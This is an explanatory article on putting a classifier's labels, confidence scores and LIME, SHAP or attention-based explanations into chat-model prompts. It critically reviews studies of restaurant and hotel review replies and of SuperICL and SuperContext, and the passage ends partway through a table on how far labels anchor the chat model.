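# Steering chat models with a classifier's predictions and explanations

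## What does it mean to give a chat model a label and reasons?

A classifier is a model, usually a small one, that sorts inputs into fixed categories, such as spam or not spam, good or bad credit risk, or one of 32 emotions. The category it predicts is the label, and the probability it assigns to that label is its confidence. A chat model is a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that writes free text in answer to a prompt. A company can cheaply train a classifier on its own records, but the classifier can only sort inputs. A chat model can write a decent letter to a customer, but it usually hasn't been trained on those records.

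Since at least 2023, researchers have tried combining classifiers with chat models by writing the classifier's output into the chat model's prompt. Some add only the label, while others also add reasons, meaning an account of which words or features of the input led to the label. Either addition may have little effect, because the chat model can already read the message. The questions are therefore whether the additions change what the chat model does, whether the reasons have any effect beyond the label's, and what happens when the reasons are wrong.

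### From message to reply

Suppose a restaurant receives this review:

> Booked a table for seven o'clock and waited forty minutes. The waiter shrugged when I asked why. Poor service for these prices.

The review goes first to a classifier trained on past reviews, which returns the label "influential negative review" with a confidence of 0.60. An explanation method then probes the classifier to score each word in the review, and "service" and "waiter" score highest. A program puts the label and those two words into a prompt, along with the review and a request for a reply. The chat model has no access to the classifier, and neither model's parameters change, so the classifier can influence the reply only through a sentence or two of the prompt.

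Shen (2024), in *From prediction to explanation*, built a pipeline of this kind for reviews from the Chinese site Dianping, and put one review to ChatGPT with no context, with the label only, and with the label plus reasons. For the invented review, the three conditions would look like this:

| Condition | Text of the prompt |
|---|---|
| No context | Write a short reply from the management to this review. *[review]* |
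| Label only | This is an influential negative review. Write a short reply from the management. *[review]* |
| Label plus reasons | This is an influential negative review. Its key words are "service" and "waiter". Write a short reply from the management. *[review]* |

Every prompt includes the full review, so the reasons add no new words, only the information that these two matter more than the others. The label is partly new information. Anyone can see that the review is negative, but Shen used "influential" to mean that a review had more than three "helpful" votes from other users. The prompts don't include that definition, so ChatGPT has only the everyday sense of the word.

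The prompts in *Small Models are Valuable Plug-ins for Large Language Models* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) name the classifier and give its label, and they add its confidence in brackets, such as 0.82. They do this both for the case to be answered and for a set of solved examples placed before it (a few-shot prompt). *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models* (Krishna, Ma and colleagues, 2023) is closer to teaching by demonstration than to annotating a message, because it attaches reasons only to the solved examples and adds nothing to the new case. The reasons are words that support the true answer to each example, whatever the small model would have predicted.

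The chat model's job varies too. It picks an answer in those two studies and writes to a customer in Shen's. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026), it explains a decision that a classifier has already made, such as refusing a loan, to the person affected. The prompt supplies the applicant's details, the predicted probability, the threshold for refusal, the three most important features with their scores, and a short explanation of what the scores mean. The output is a narrative, a prose account of the decision.

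### Where the reasons come from

Most of the reasons in these studies start as feature attributions, which score each word or feature by how much it contributed to the label. LIME and SHAP, the two best-known methods for computing these scores, treat the classifier as a black box and measure how its output changes when parts of the input are removed.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. For a text, the method makes many copies of the message with random words deleted, runs each copy through the classifier and records the score. It then fits a simple linear model to those scores, choosing the word weights that make this sum as small as possible:

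$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $x$ is the original message, $z$ is one of the damaged copies, and $f(z)$ is the probability that the classifier gives the label on that copy. $z'$ represents the same copy as a row with a one for each word kept and a zero for each word dropped, and $g(z')$ is the linear model's estimate, the sum of the weights of the words kept. The bracket is the linear model's error on that copy, squared so that errors in either direction count. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ makes copies closer to the original count for more. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to $\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance between the texts and $\sigma$ controls how fast the factor falls as that distance grows.

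The explanation method also limits the number of weighted words to some small number $K$, since a list of two hundred would be too long to use. The remaining words and their weights are the reasons. They describe the classifier's behaviour only around this one message, so "service" might count heavily in one review and hardly at all in another.

SHAP takes its rule from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the classifier's score as the winnings. With $F$ for the set of all features and $f(S)$ for the score when only the features in $S$ are present, feature $i$ receives

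$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the rise in the score when $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly those features come before $i$. So the formula adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the score rises when $i$ is added.

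For example, suppose only the words "service" and "waiter" vary in a restaurant review, and the classifier's score for "influential" is 0.10 with neither word, 0.30 with "service" alone, 0.20 with "waiter" alone and 0.60 with both. Adding "service" raises the score by 0.20 if it comes first and by 0.40 if it comes after "waiter", which averages to 0.30. Adding "waiter" raises the score by 0.10 if it comes first and by 0.30 if it comes second, which averages to 0.20. The two averages add up to 0.50, the difference between the score with both words and the score with neither.

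Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and LIME does not guarantee it. A linear model fitted to the same four scores, counting all four equally, again gives the words weights of 0.30 and 0.20, but its constant is 0.05. It therefore predicts 0.55 for the full review, while the classifier gave 0.60. Lundberg and Lee proved that one choice of $\pi_x$ removes this difference and makes a LIME-style regression compute SHAP values.

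In this example, the words add 0.20 and 0.10 separately, and another 0.20 when both are present. SHAP splits that extra 0.20 evenly between them, giving scores of 0.30 and 0.20, so someone who sees only the scores can't tell that the combination mattered.

Exact SHAP values take too much computation for most texts. The invented review has only 22 words but more than four million subsets of them, so in practice the software samples subsets or approximates the values. The definition of a "missing" feature can also vary. For a loan application, the software usually averages over the values that the missing feature might have taken. For text, *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which is to hide sets of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), measure the change in the classifier's probability, and then sum the fragment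 scores into a score for each word.

Attention weights are a different kind of explanation because they come from inside the classifier. Many neural classifiers turn each word of a message into a vector, give each vector a weight between 0 and 1 such that the weights sum to 1, and blend the vectors in those proportions before computing the label. A word with a weight of 0.4 supplies 40 per cent of the blend. Since the classifier computes these weights anyway, treating the largest as the reason for the label is easy, though not necessarily correct. *Enhancing Empathetic Response Generation by Augmenting LLMs with Small-scale Empathetic Models* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2024) takes the word on which an emotion classifier puts most weight as the cause of the speaker's emotion and writes it into the chat model's prompt. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*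 (2025) interprets the weights on whole sentences of a legal case in much the same way.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether that reading is legitimate. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued against it. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that it depends on what one means by an explanation, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still found no decisive theoretical support for either side. One reason for caution is that the vector for "waiter" may already contain information from the surrounding words when the weights are applied, so a large weight on it does not necessarily mean that the word itself was responsible for the prediction.

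Every method requires someone to turn numbers into prompt text, a step that gets too little attention. Krishna and colleagues, who score words by gradients (how sharply the classifier's output responds to small changes in a word's vector), insert the five top-scoring words into a fixed sentence that calls them important clues to the answer. *Self-AMPLIFY* (2024) also converts a row of scores into a sentence. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gives GPT-4o the features, the label and the SHAP-based reasons, and has it write the explanation that people will read. A list of key words omits the sizes of the scores. It can also omit their signs, in which case a word that counted against the label looks the same as one that counted for it.

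### Faithful, correct and plausible

Reasons are faithful when they match what led the classifier to its label. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard account of faithfulness and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the reasons.

Suppose the restaurant's classifier has picked up a quirk from its training data, where reviews that mention a clock time tend to collect votes, and the word "seven" decided its prediction. Reasons that list "seven" would then be faithful, although they look silly, while reasons that list "service" and "waiter" would look sensible but be unfaithful. The label could be right whichever reasons are given, and if the review gets no votes, the label is wrong but reasons that list "seven" are still faithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher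 Camburu that likewise distinguishes describing how a model reached its decision from giving the right argument for the task.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell whether reasons are faithful by reading them, because anyone who knew the classifier well enough to judge would not need the reasons. Correct answers do not show that the reasons are faithful either, since an explanation method should explain mistakes as well as successes. A more direct check is to delete the words given as reasons and see whether the classifier's score falls. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass every such test, and they would rather measure how faithful reasons are for a given task or kind of input than sort methods into faithful and unfaithful.

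Their worst case is a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending and on convincing but unfaithful reasons for it. A chat model is in much the same position. It has only the prompt, and nothing there distinguishes a true account of the classifier from a merely plausible one.

### Why a label could matter at all

The simplest possibility is that the label adds information. A classifier may have learned from thousands of past cases, far more than fit into a prompt, and its label reflects some of what it learned. Xu and colleagues justify their design by arguing that the small model supplies knowledge of the task and the large one a general grasp of language, and that the large model can use the classifier's confidence to judge how far to rely on the label. A prediction of how other customers will vote on a review adds information that the text does not show, whereas the label "negative"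 adds very little to a review that ends in "poor service". If labels help by adding information, they should help most where the message leaves the matter open, and wrong labels should do damage.

The added label and reasons may instead direct the chat model's attention, in the everyday sense rather than the sense of a classifier's attention weights. They supply no new facts but make part of the message more prominent. The invented review mentions a late table, a shrug and high prices, and a two-sentence reply cannot cover everything. Naming "waiter" makes the reply more likely to address the shrug. Krishna and colleagues describe their method as prompting the model to pay attention to key words, and Yang and colleagues instruct the chat model to focus on the words they supply. On this account, the key words should work about as well without the label, and badly chosen key words should pull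 the reply towards the wrong detail.

The label may also act as an implied instruction. Someone who tells an assistant "this is an influential negative review" just before asking for a reply presumably wants that fact to affect the reply, which suggests that the reply should be careful, apologetic and concerned. A plain request to apologise might then produce the same reply without a classifier. Key words can work this way too, since "its key words are service and waiter" is close to "mention the service and the waiter".

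Developers' own documents make this a reasonable expectation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes a chain of command for reconciling instructions from different sources. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on that document, summarises one of its rules as putting explicit instructions above implicit ones at the same level, which presupposes that implicit instructions carry some weight. Anthropic's *System Prompts* says that the text Anthropic places before every conversation in its Claude apps both supplies facts, such as the date, and encourages certain behaviours.

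The label's position in the prompt might matter as well. Under the 2024 version of the Model Spec, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, models should by default treat instructions inside quoted text or data files as information rather than orders. A label that a developer writes as a plain sentence above the review could therefore influence the model more than the same label in an attached data record.

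## What happened when ChatGPT answered the same review with and without them?

Shen's December 2024 comparison takes up two paragraphs and a table near the end of a paper that is mostly about a classifier. It still deserves a close look because Shen appears to be the only one who has tried all three conditions on a chat model that had to write to a customer. The label and key words given to ChatGPT came from that classifier, so the classifier's quality matters too.

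### The classifier and its explanations

Shen collected 101,338 negative reviews (two stars or fewer out of five) of 43 restaurants in Chengdu. The classifier had to pick out the influential ones. Shen measured influence by helpful votes, partly because people who vote for a complaint have often had the same problem, so the votes point to faults the restaurant ought to fix.

The best version combined BERT, a language model from Google that Shen trained further on the reviews, with eleven other features, such as the star rating, the number of photos and whether the reviewer was a member of the platform. Its precision was 0.682, so about 32 of every 100 reviews it flagged as influential were not. Its recall was 0.635, so it missed about 36 of every 100 influential reviews. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.657. BERT alone scored 0.640, so the extra features helped only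 a little.

The accuracy of 0.878 looks better mostly because influential reviews are rare. Their share of all reviews, $p$, can be estimated from the published scores. The misses come to $0.365p$ and the false alarms to $0.635p \times 0.318/0.682$, or about $0.296p$. Together they must equal the error rate of 0.122, so $p$ is about 0.18. A program that never flagged anything would therefore have been right about 82 per cent of the time.

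Precision is probably the most important metric for writing replies. If the label changes what ChatGPT writes, about a third of the changed replies in daily use would go to reviews that few people had found helpful. This may not matter much here, since an unnecessary apology does a restaurant little harm, but it does mean that the label is fairly unreliable.

Shen explained the classifier's predictions in two ways. SHAP scored the eleven features, and the most important were the review's length, the number of replies from other users, the reviewer's anonymity and the number of photos. In one example, the review's length, six photos and two-star rating pushed the prediction towards "influential", while the lack of replies and of a verified purchase pushed it the other way. This gives a manager little to use when writing to the customer. The reply count is also a problem because it grows over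 time, much as the votes do, and would be close to zero for a review posted an hour ago.

LIME scored the individual words, and Shen passed only LIME's words to ChatGPT. The prompt therefore left out everything SHAP had ranked highly. Even if LIME's scores were accurate, they covered only part of what led to the label.

### Three prompts and three replies

The reviewer had ordered three dishes for two people and paid 354, presumably in yuan. The reviewer thought the food was average and asked why the restaurant was ranked first. Shortly after they started eating, a waiter asked them to pay because the cashier was about to finish work. The reviewer called the service really disappointing and ended by asking whether the good reviews and rankings were "just manipulated".

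Since ChatGPT tends to write at length, Shen limited each reply to two sentences. The three prompts were worded much like those for the invented review, except that the key words were different: "the words waiter, service, artificially generated are the keywords". ChatGPT's replies differed as follows:

| Condition | Where the apology comes | What the reply mentions | What the reply promises |
|---|---|---|---|
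| No context | Second sentence, after thanks for the feedback | Only a "disappointing experience" | Nothing |
| Label only | First sentence, followed by thanks | "exceptional service and quality dishes" | To address "your concerns" |
| Label plus reasons | First sentence, with no thanks | The service and the waiter | To "address the issue with the waiter" so that it doesn't happen again |

In Shen's view, each addition improved the reply. Without context, ChatGPT wrote a general reply, much like the templates many businesses already use. When given the label, it adopted a "proactive and customer-centric tone" by starting with an apology. When given the key words as well, it addressed the specific problem that had spoiled the meal.

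### How well the replies support that reading

The claim about the label looks weak when the replies are compared. The no-context reply already contains an apology, and both replies use the phrase "disappointing experience". The label only moved the apology from the second sentence to the first. The promise to address the customer's concerns is a more substantial change, and better evidence of a proactive tone than the apology Shen points to. But the label-only reply is also about twice as long as the no-context one (roughly 35 words against 17), which leaves more room for a promise. The label-only reply would also suit almost any restaurant complaint.

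The effect of the key words is harder to dismiss. The word "waiter" was always in the review, but it appeared in a reply only when the prompt singled it out, as one would expect if key words make part of the message more prominent. They may also have kept the food out of the reply. The label-only reply mentioned dishes, though only in a stock phrase, while the reply with reasons doesn't mention the food at all. It also leaves out the price and the early request for payment, which was the actual incident.

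The reply also leaves out "artificially generated", even though it was one of the three key words. Shen's English version of the review has "manipulated" where this phrase would be, so the two are probably different translations of the same Chinese. If ChatGPT was given the English text, it may have had nothing to connect the phrase to. Or it may have avoided discussing fake rankings in a public reply, as many human managers would. One reply isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

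The reply's most specific-looking part, the promise to "address the issue with the waiter", is also a problem because it blames an employee for what was probably the restaurant's own practice. In the review, the waiter passed on the news that the cashier was leaving. The waiter may have been rude about it, but the customer doesn't mention that, and the obvious fault is a closing routine that interrupts people's dinner. ChatGPT might have made this mistake anyway, but the prompt made it more likely by including "waiter", a word that had raised a classifier's score, without explaining what had gone wrong.

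The prompt also described the words only as "keywords". It did not tell ChatGPT that they explained a classification, or even that there was a classifier. If a person had picked the same three words, the prompt would have been identical. So the comparison tests the effect of naming some words in a prompt, which is a much simpler idea than using explainable AI to guide a reply. Shen did not try a plain instruction to respond to the customer's specific complaint. Because the complaint was already in the review, that might have worked just as well, or even better, since ChatGPT could then have picked out the early bill itself.

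The evidence is one review and one reply per condition. The version of ChatGPT is not named, and only Shen judged the results. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so a second run could have put the apology somewhere else. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and it may affect how readers respond. *Generative AI vs. humans in online hotel review management* used GPT to answer 32,129 hotel reviews and measured how closely the managers' own replies resembled GPT's. People tended to find the exchange more helpful when the manager's reply resembled GPT's high-temperature replies, particularly for positive reviews. Resemblance to its low-temperature replies was associated with negative outcomes. These are only correlations, but they are a reason not to read much into small differences between single replies.

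Shen's paper presents the comparison as an exploration of a possible use, and its discussion says only that predictions and explanations "could potentially" improve replies. That caution seems about right. The comparison makes it plausible that ChatGPT will mention a word if the prompt names it, but it leaves more or less open whether the label is useful.

### Other ways to make automatic replies less generic

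No published study appears to have repeated the three-way comparison with ChatGPT or a current model. But researchers have studied bland automatic replies since before ChatGPT existed, and some of their results are relevant to the same question.

The closest earlier experiment is in *Automating App Review Response Generation* (2020), which describes a neural network trained on about 280,000 pairs of app reviews and developers' replies. The experiment started with a network given only the review, then added one kind of extra information at a time. It scored the generated replies with BLEU, which counts how many short runs of words a reply shares with the developer's actual reply.

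| Information given to the network | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| Review only | 21.61 |
| Review and sentiment score | 22.19 |
| Review and length of the review | 24.22 |
| Review and topic key words | 24.34 |
| Review and star rating | 26.90 |
| Review and app category | 31.53 |
| All of these | 36.17 |

The sentiment score, which a program had computed from the text of the review, hardly helped. Marking the key words helped somewhat more, and the largest gains came from the star rating and the app category, which the network could not simply get from the text. This fits the idea that a label is useful when it adds information. But the category may have helped because it made it much easier to guess which developer was replying and what stock phrases it used, since the data covered 58 apps in 15 categories. The network could also learn during training how to use each extra input, whereas ChatGPT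 had to work out from one sentence why it was being told that a review was influential.

BLEU is a poor guide to specificity because businesses' own replies are often generic. *Improving Specificity in Review Response Generation with Data-Driven Data Filtering* (Kew and Volk, 2022) removed generic material from the data used to train a reply model, cutting the data by 60 per cent, and the resulting models could write more specific and useful replies. *Generation of Diverse Responses to Reviews of Accommodations* (Shirai, Murakoshi and Kertkeidkachorn, 2024) similarly filtered a set of Japanese hotel replies. Its measure of variety rose from 0.031 to 0.059, while BLEU fell from 0.123 to 0.066. The paper attributes the fall to the hotels' real replies, many of which were so stereotyped that a stereotyped model matched them better.

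Shirai and colleagues use a classifier differently, to sort the sentences of a review into complaints and everything else, with an accuracy of about 0.89. A second model then writes a response to each complaint, and a program joins the responses. The classifier's label determines which sentences get a response but never appears in a prompt. For the Chengdu review, a system like this would at least have tried to address the price and the food, neither of which Shen's three key words helped bring into ChatGPT's response.

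Better instructions can also improve replies without a classifier. In *Self-Improving Customer Review Response Generation Based on LLMs*, Azov, Pelc and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer app reviews, used a language model to score the answers and suggest improvements, and rewrote the prompt accordingly. They repeated this until the scores were high enough or stopped rising. People rated the resulting replies more than 8.5 per cent higher than those from the original prompt. The rewriting drew on replies by human experts, so it involved much more than adding a line about specific complaints. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that Shen's key words did something an instruction could not.

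Two more recent systems do put labels into the prompt. *PARAN* (Park, Yun and Kim, 2025) infers a customer's preferences and likely background from a short review on a Korean food delivery app, then adds these traits to the request for a reply. It reports more relevant and more personal replies. The prompt includes the inferred traits but not the reasons for inferring them, so the system is closer to the label-only condition than to label plus reasons.

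*Zero-Shot Complaint Classification and Style-Controlled Response Generation via Large Language Models* (Lin, Lai and Liu, 2026) goes further by using the label to tell the model which tone to take. A classifier scores each review from −1 to 1, and a fixed rule converts the score into a tone: apologetic below −0.6, empathetic from there to −0.3, and so on up to humorous for the happiest customers. The prompt then contains the review, the score, the type of complaint and the tone. It therefore states an instruction that ChatGPT may have had to infer from "influential negative review". Lin and colleagues report BLEU scores but no replies written without the labels, so their results can't show whether the labels improved anything.

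### Training on managers' replies

The most thorough recent study is *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (Wang and Ge, 2026). Wang and Ge fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta, by training it further on 1,200 TripAdvisor hotel reviews and the managers' replies. The method also needed a worse reply to each review, so that the model could learn to prefer the better one. Wang and Ge first had GPT-4 sort the complaints into those mostly about unfair procedures, such as delays, and those mostly about unfair treatment by staff. Earlier research had suggested that complaints about procedures call mainly for rational content, such as an explanation or redress, and complaints about treatment mainly for emotional content, such as an apology. GPT-4 then wrote replies with the wrong balance of rational and emotional content.

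This method also uses a label, but only during training. When the finished model answers a new review, it gets the same plain instruction as the unmodified Llama 2 and GPT-4. Wang and Ge ran an ablation, removing one part of their training method at a time, but none of those parts was a label or a reason in the prompt.

Three people compared the replies to 200 negative reviews. Overall, they preferred the fine-tuned model in 71.8 per cent of comparisons and GPT-4 in 7.2 per cent, and the rest were ties. For positive reviews the gap was much smaller, at 32.0 per cent to 22.7 per cent. GPT-4 and Llama 2 date from 2023, so the margins may not hold for current models.

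One of the smaller results is more relevant to Shen than the main ones. For complaints mainly about procedures, only 2 per cent of GPT-4's replies had the recommended balance of more explanation and redress than apology and sympathy. The fine-tuned model's figure was still low, at 22 per cent. GPT-4 seems to have leaned heavily towards emotional content without any label, much as ChatGPT apologised in Shen's no-context condition. If chat models usually did this at the time, a label that mainly made the apology more prominent was pushing ChatGPT further in a direction it already tended to go.

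Wang and Ge also ran into a problem that key words can't solve, which is that managers' replies are full of facts the reviews don't contain. In one example, a guest complained that a motel's refrigerator was in a hot, unventilated cabinet. The manager replied that it was there to keep the motor quiet while guests slept, and that the cabinet had plenty of airspace. A model trained on such replies without being given the facts learns to make facts up. In a check of 40 negative reviews, the version that Wang and Ge trained this way invented an average of 5.8 facts per reply. When they had GPT-4 extract the facts from each manager's reply and added them to the model's input during training, the average fell to 0.07.

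The motel manager's answer includes specifics that ChatGPT's answer to the Chengdu customer lacks. Someone at the restaurant would have to explain why the cashier left while people were still eating and whether that would change. Neither the review nor the classifier's key words contained that information, and ChatGPT instead added a promise about the waiter that nobody at the restaurant had made.

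## How far does a bare label move the model?

Shen could only compare ChatGPT's replies to restaurant customers by reading them, because such replies have no single right answer. Classification tasks do, so researchers can give a chat model a classifier's label, ask it to classify the same text, and count how often it follows or overrides the label and how often its overrides are right. Two teams ran experiments like this in 2023. In both, the chat model usually gave the classifier's answer, and on one test it did so even though it scored much better alone.

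### Labels in a few-shot prompt

Xu and colleagues named their method SuperICL after in-context learning, which means learning from examples in a prompt. They first trained RoBERTa, a small language model from Facebook, on the full training set for each task. They then added RoBERTa's label and confidence to 32 solved examples and to the new case. GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) gave the final answer.

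Because the examples also include the correct answers, they can show GPT-3.5 when RoBERTa's predictions are unreliable. In one example, RoBERTa predicts with a confidence of 0.51 that two news sentences are equivalent, but the correct answer is that they are not. In the next, it predicts the correct answer with a confidence of 0.98.

The tests came from GLUE, a standard set of language tasks. GPT-3.5 averaged 81.32 with the examples alone, RoBERTa averaged 88.68, and the combination averaged 89.90. The labels helped GPT-3.5 a lot, but the combination beat RoBERTa alone by only 1.22 points. Even that figure may overstate the gain, because the published averages are not plain means of the eight scores in the same table (the combination's plain mean is 87.54). On six of the eight, the combination beat RoBERTa by less than 0.7 points.

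Xu and colleagues also ran an ablation on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI), whether a line from a film review is positive (SST-2), and whether two news sentences mean the same thing (MRPC).

| What GPT-3.5 received with the case | MNLI | SST-2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, without RoBERTa's output | 80.80 | 91.39 | 60.05 |
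| Label only | 88.84 | 96.44 | 83.58 |
| Label and confidence | 88.89 | 96.44 | 83.59 |
| Label and examples | 88.75 | 96.67 | 83.09 |
| Label, confidence and examples | 89.31 | 96.79 | 86.03 |
| *RoBERTa alone, for comparison* | 88.68 | 96.44 | 83.09 |

A bare label brought GPT-3.5 within half a point of RoBERTa on all three tasks. Nearly all of this effect came from the label on the case itself. When Xu and colleagues kept RoBERTa's output on the examples but removed it from the case, the MRPC score was only 65.69.

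The jump on MRPC from 60.05 to 83.58 is partly luck, though. GPT-3.5's score without RoBERTa ranged from 60.05 to 73.53 over five random draws of examples, and the table uses the worst draw.

### When GPT-3.5 overrode RoBERTa

With the full prompt, GPT-3.5 overrode 0.22 per cent of RoBERTa's labels on MNLI, 0.23 per cent on SST-2 and 12.5 per cent on MRPC. Its overrides were right 81.81 per cent of the time on MNLI, 100 per cent on SST-2 and 64.71 per cent on MRPC. For every 100 MRPC pairs, it therefore corrected about eight labels and changed about four from right to wrong.

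These counts don't fit the scores exactly. The table above shows a gain of 0.63 points on MNLI, but changing 0.22 per cent of the answers can raise accuracy by at most 0.22 points. That would fit the gain of 0.14 on MNLI's second test set, so the counts and the scores may come from different data. Either way, GPT-3.5 hardly ever disagreed with RoBERTa on two of the three tasks.

On MRPC, the overrides were concentrated where RoBERTa's confidence was low, as Xu and colleagues had hoped. But low confidence only indicates that the classifier may be wrong, which doesn't mean the chat model will do better. In one of their cases, RoBERTa classified praise for the last 45 minutes of a film as negative, with a confidence of 0.54, and GPT-3.5 corrected it. In another, RoBERTa correctly labeled "Without the discount, nobody would buy the stock" as contradicting "Nobody would buy the stock if there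 was a discount", with a confidence of 0.6, and GPT-3.5 changed the label to a wrong one.

The same problem was larger in Urdu. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment in 15 languages with a multilingual classifier, and combining it with GPT-3.5 beat the classifier alone in every language except Urdu. In Urdu, the classifier scored 63.57 alone, GPT-3.5 scored 51.18 alone, and the two together scored 57.90. GPT-3.5 evidently replaced correct labels with wrong ones in a language it handled poorly. The prompt included the classifier's confidence but no information about how unreliable GPT-3.5's own judgment was.

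### Labels with and without confidence

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Knowledge Makes Large Language Models Better In-Context Learners*, gave their classifier, ELECTRA-large, the harder job of labelling text from a different source than its training data. (They are a different team from the Yang and colleagues who worked on empathetic replies.) For sentiment, for example, the classifier trained on sentences from film reviews and then labelled reviews from sites such as Amazon and Yelp. This is closer to ordinary business use, where incoming messages may not look much like the training data.

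They called the method SuperContext. The main version gave ChatGPT no examples, only an instruction, the text, and the classifier's label and confidence. The instruction described the label as "a reference to aid your judgment". There were 15 test sets, which the paper groups into eight tasks:

| Task | ChatGPT alone | Classifier alone | ChatGPT with label | ChatGPT with label and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
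| SST-2 (sentiment) | 94.83 | 94.84 | 94.84 | 95.19 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 41.54 | 87.30 | 77.21 | 87.24 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 81.82 | 82.66 | 82.66 | 82.91 |
| RTE (entailment) | 68.56 | 78.45 | 78.45 | 78.71 |
| MRPC (same meaning?) | 60.23 | 63.60 | 63.60 | 63.87 |
| QQP (same question?) | 43.23 | 78.08 | 78.08 | 78.65 |
| STS-B (similarity) | 72.61 | 80.74 | 80.74 | 78.75 |
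| CoLA (grammar) | 39.05 | 40.29 | 40.29 | 41.47 |
| Average | 66.67 | 79.86 | 78.43 | 80.05 |

With the label but no confidence, ChatGPT's score matches the classifier's to two decimals on seven of the eight tasks. The obvious explanation is that ChatGPT copied the label every time, or so nearly every time that the score didn't change. The scores would also match if ChatGPT had corrected exactly as many labels as it made wrong, but that is very unlikely to happen seven times with thousands of test items per task. A clerical error in the table is also possible, and the paper doesn't comment on the match. SuperICL has a weaker version of this pattern, since GPT-3.5 also matched RoBERTa exactly on MRPC when it had labels and examples but no confidence.

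MNLI was the exception. ChatGPT with the bare label scored 10 points below the classifier there, so it must have overridden at least one label in ten, usually for the worse. Adding the classifier's confidence brought ChatGPT's score back to almost exactly the classifier's.

Confidence seems to have stopped ChatGPT from overriding good labels on MNLI, but led it to override a few bad ones on most of the other tasks, for gains that were mostly under 0.6 of a point. On STS-B the score fell by two points. Overall, ChatGPT with labels and confidence beat the classifier by 0.19 points, a very small gain for adding a much larger model.

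Yang and colleagues found that ChatGPT reversed 3.02 per cent of the classifier's labels, and that 57.88 per cent of those reversals were right. These figures appear to be for the version that includes the classifier's confidence, because they reproduce that version's scores on several tasks. On QNLI, for example, ChatGPT reversed 15.11 per cent of 2,866 labels and was right 50.81 per cent of the time. That comes to about 433 changed answers for a net gain of seven correct ones, which matches the rise in score from 82.66 to 82.91.

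On MRPC the classifier was wrong about 36 per cent of the time, yet ChatGPT reversed only 1.4 per cent of the classifier's labels. Most of those reversals were right, but they corrected only about one wrong label in thirty.

The same team also tried a small version of Llama 2, which reversed just 0.5 per cent of labels. Its label-only results are hard to interpret because some may come from the wrong data. Llama 2 and ChatGPT had test sets of different sizes, and the classifier scored differently on each, yet five of Llama 2's eight label-only scores are within 0.1 of the classifier's scores on ChatGPT's test set.

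Yang and colleagues also found that ChatGPT was more accurate on items where the classifier was more confident. They take this as a sign that the two models work well together and that the prompt should include the confidence. But a chat model that ignored the confidence and copied every label would show the same correlation, as long as the classifier tended to be more accurate when it was more confident. Comparing results from prompts with and without the confidence gives better evidence.

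The interpreter variant of SuperContext asks ChatGPT to give reasons rather than supplying them, so it doesn't test the effect of a label plus reasons. In the sentiment version, ChatGPT had to rate from 0 to 1 how much the classifier's prediction had influenced it, then name the word or phrase that mattered most to its answer. The average fell from 80.05 to 78.77. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra request overloaded the model, and they warn that the reasons it gave may be made up.

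In Shen's experiment with restaurant reviews, the prompt stated a fairly unreliable label as fact, without a confidence score. If ChatGPT treated that label as it treated most of the bare labels in SuperContext, it accepted the label as correct.

### Small averages can hide large changes

A label can change a chat model's behaviour a good deal without changing its overall score much. Yang and colleagues also tested question answering, with passages that only sometimes contained the answer. A small model proposed an answer, which the prompt gave to ChatGPT as a "potential answer". The share of exactly correct replies rose only from 55.82 to 57.68 per cent.

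Two large changes nearly cancelled out in the overall score. On questions with no answer in the passage, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 32.35 to 54.65 per cent, because it more often replied that there was no answer. On questions that did have an answer, its accuracy fell from 79.35 to 60.71 per cent. Formatting may explain some of that drop, since the share of replies in the required format fell from 97 to 85 per cent. But the small model also seems to have made ChatGPT more cautious about answering, even when the passage contained the answer. Whether the change is an improvement overall depends on the share of questions that have answers.

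### When the classifier is the worse of the two

Following a classifier's label makes sense when the classifier is better at the task than the chat model, but it is riskier when the chat model would have done better alone. Psychologists call the pull of an earlier value on a person's judgment anchoring, and it can happen even when the value deserves little weight. A label in a prompt could affect a chat model in the same way.

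The published scores allow a rough measure of this pull. If $a$ is accuracy, then

$$\text{pull}=\frac{a_{\text{chat model}}-a_{\text{together}}}{a_{\text{chat model}}-a_{\text{classifier}}}$$

The result is 0 if the label makes no difference to the chat model's score and 1 if that score moves all the way to the classifier's. It is a crude measure because it uses overall scores and not individual answers. Four of the tests with the widest gaps between the two models give the following:

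| Test | Chat model alone | Classifier alone | Together | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, pairs of questions from Quora | 69.94 | 54.36 | 55.06 | 0.96 |
| ChatGPT, pairs of Twitter posts | 50.52 | 72.83 | 72.68 | 0.99 |
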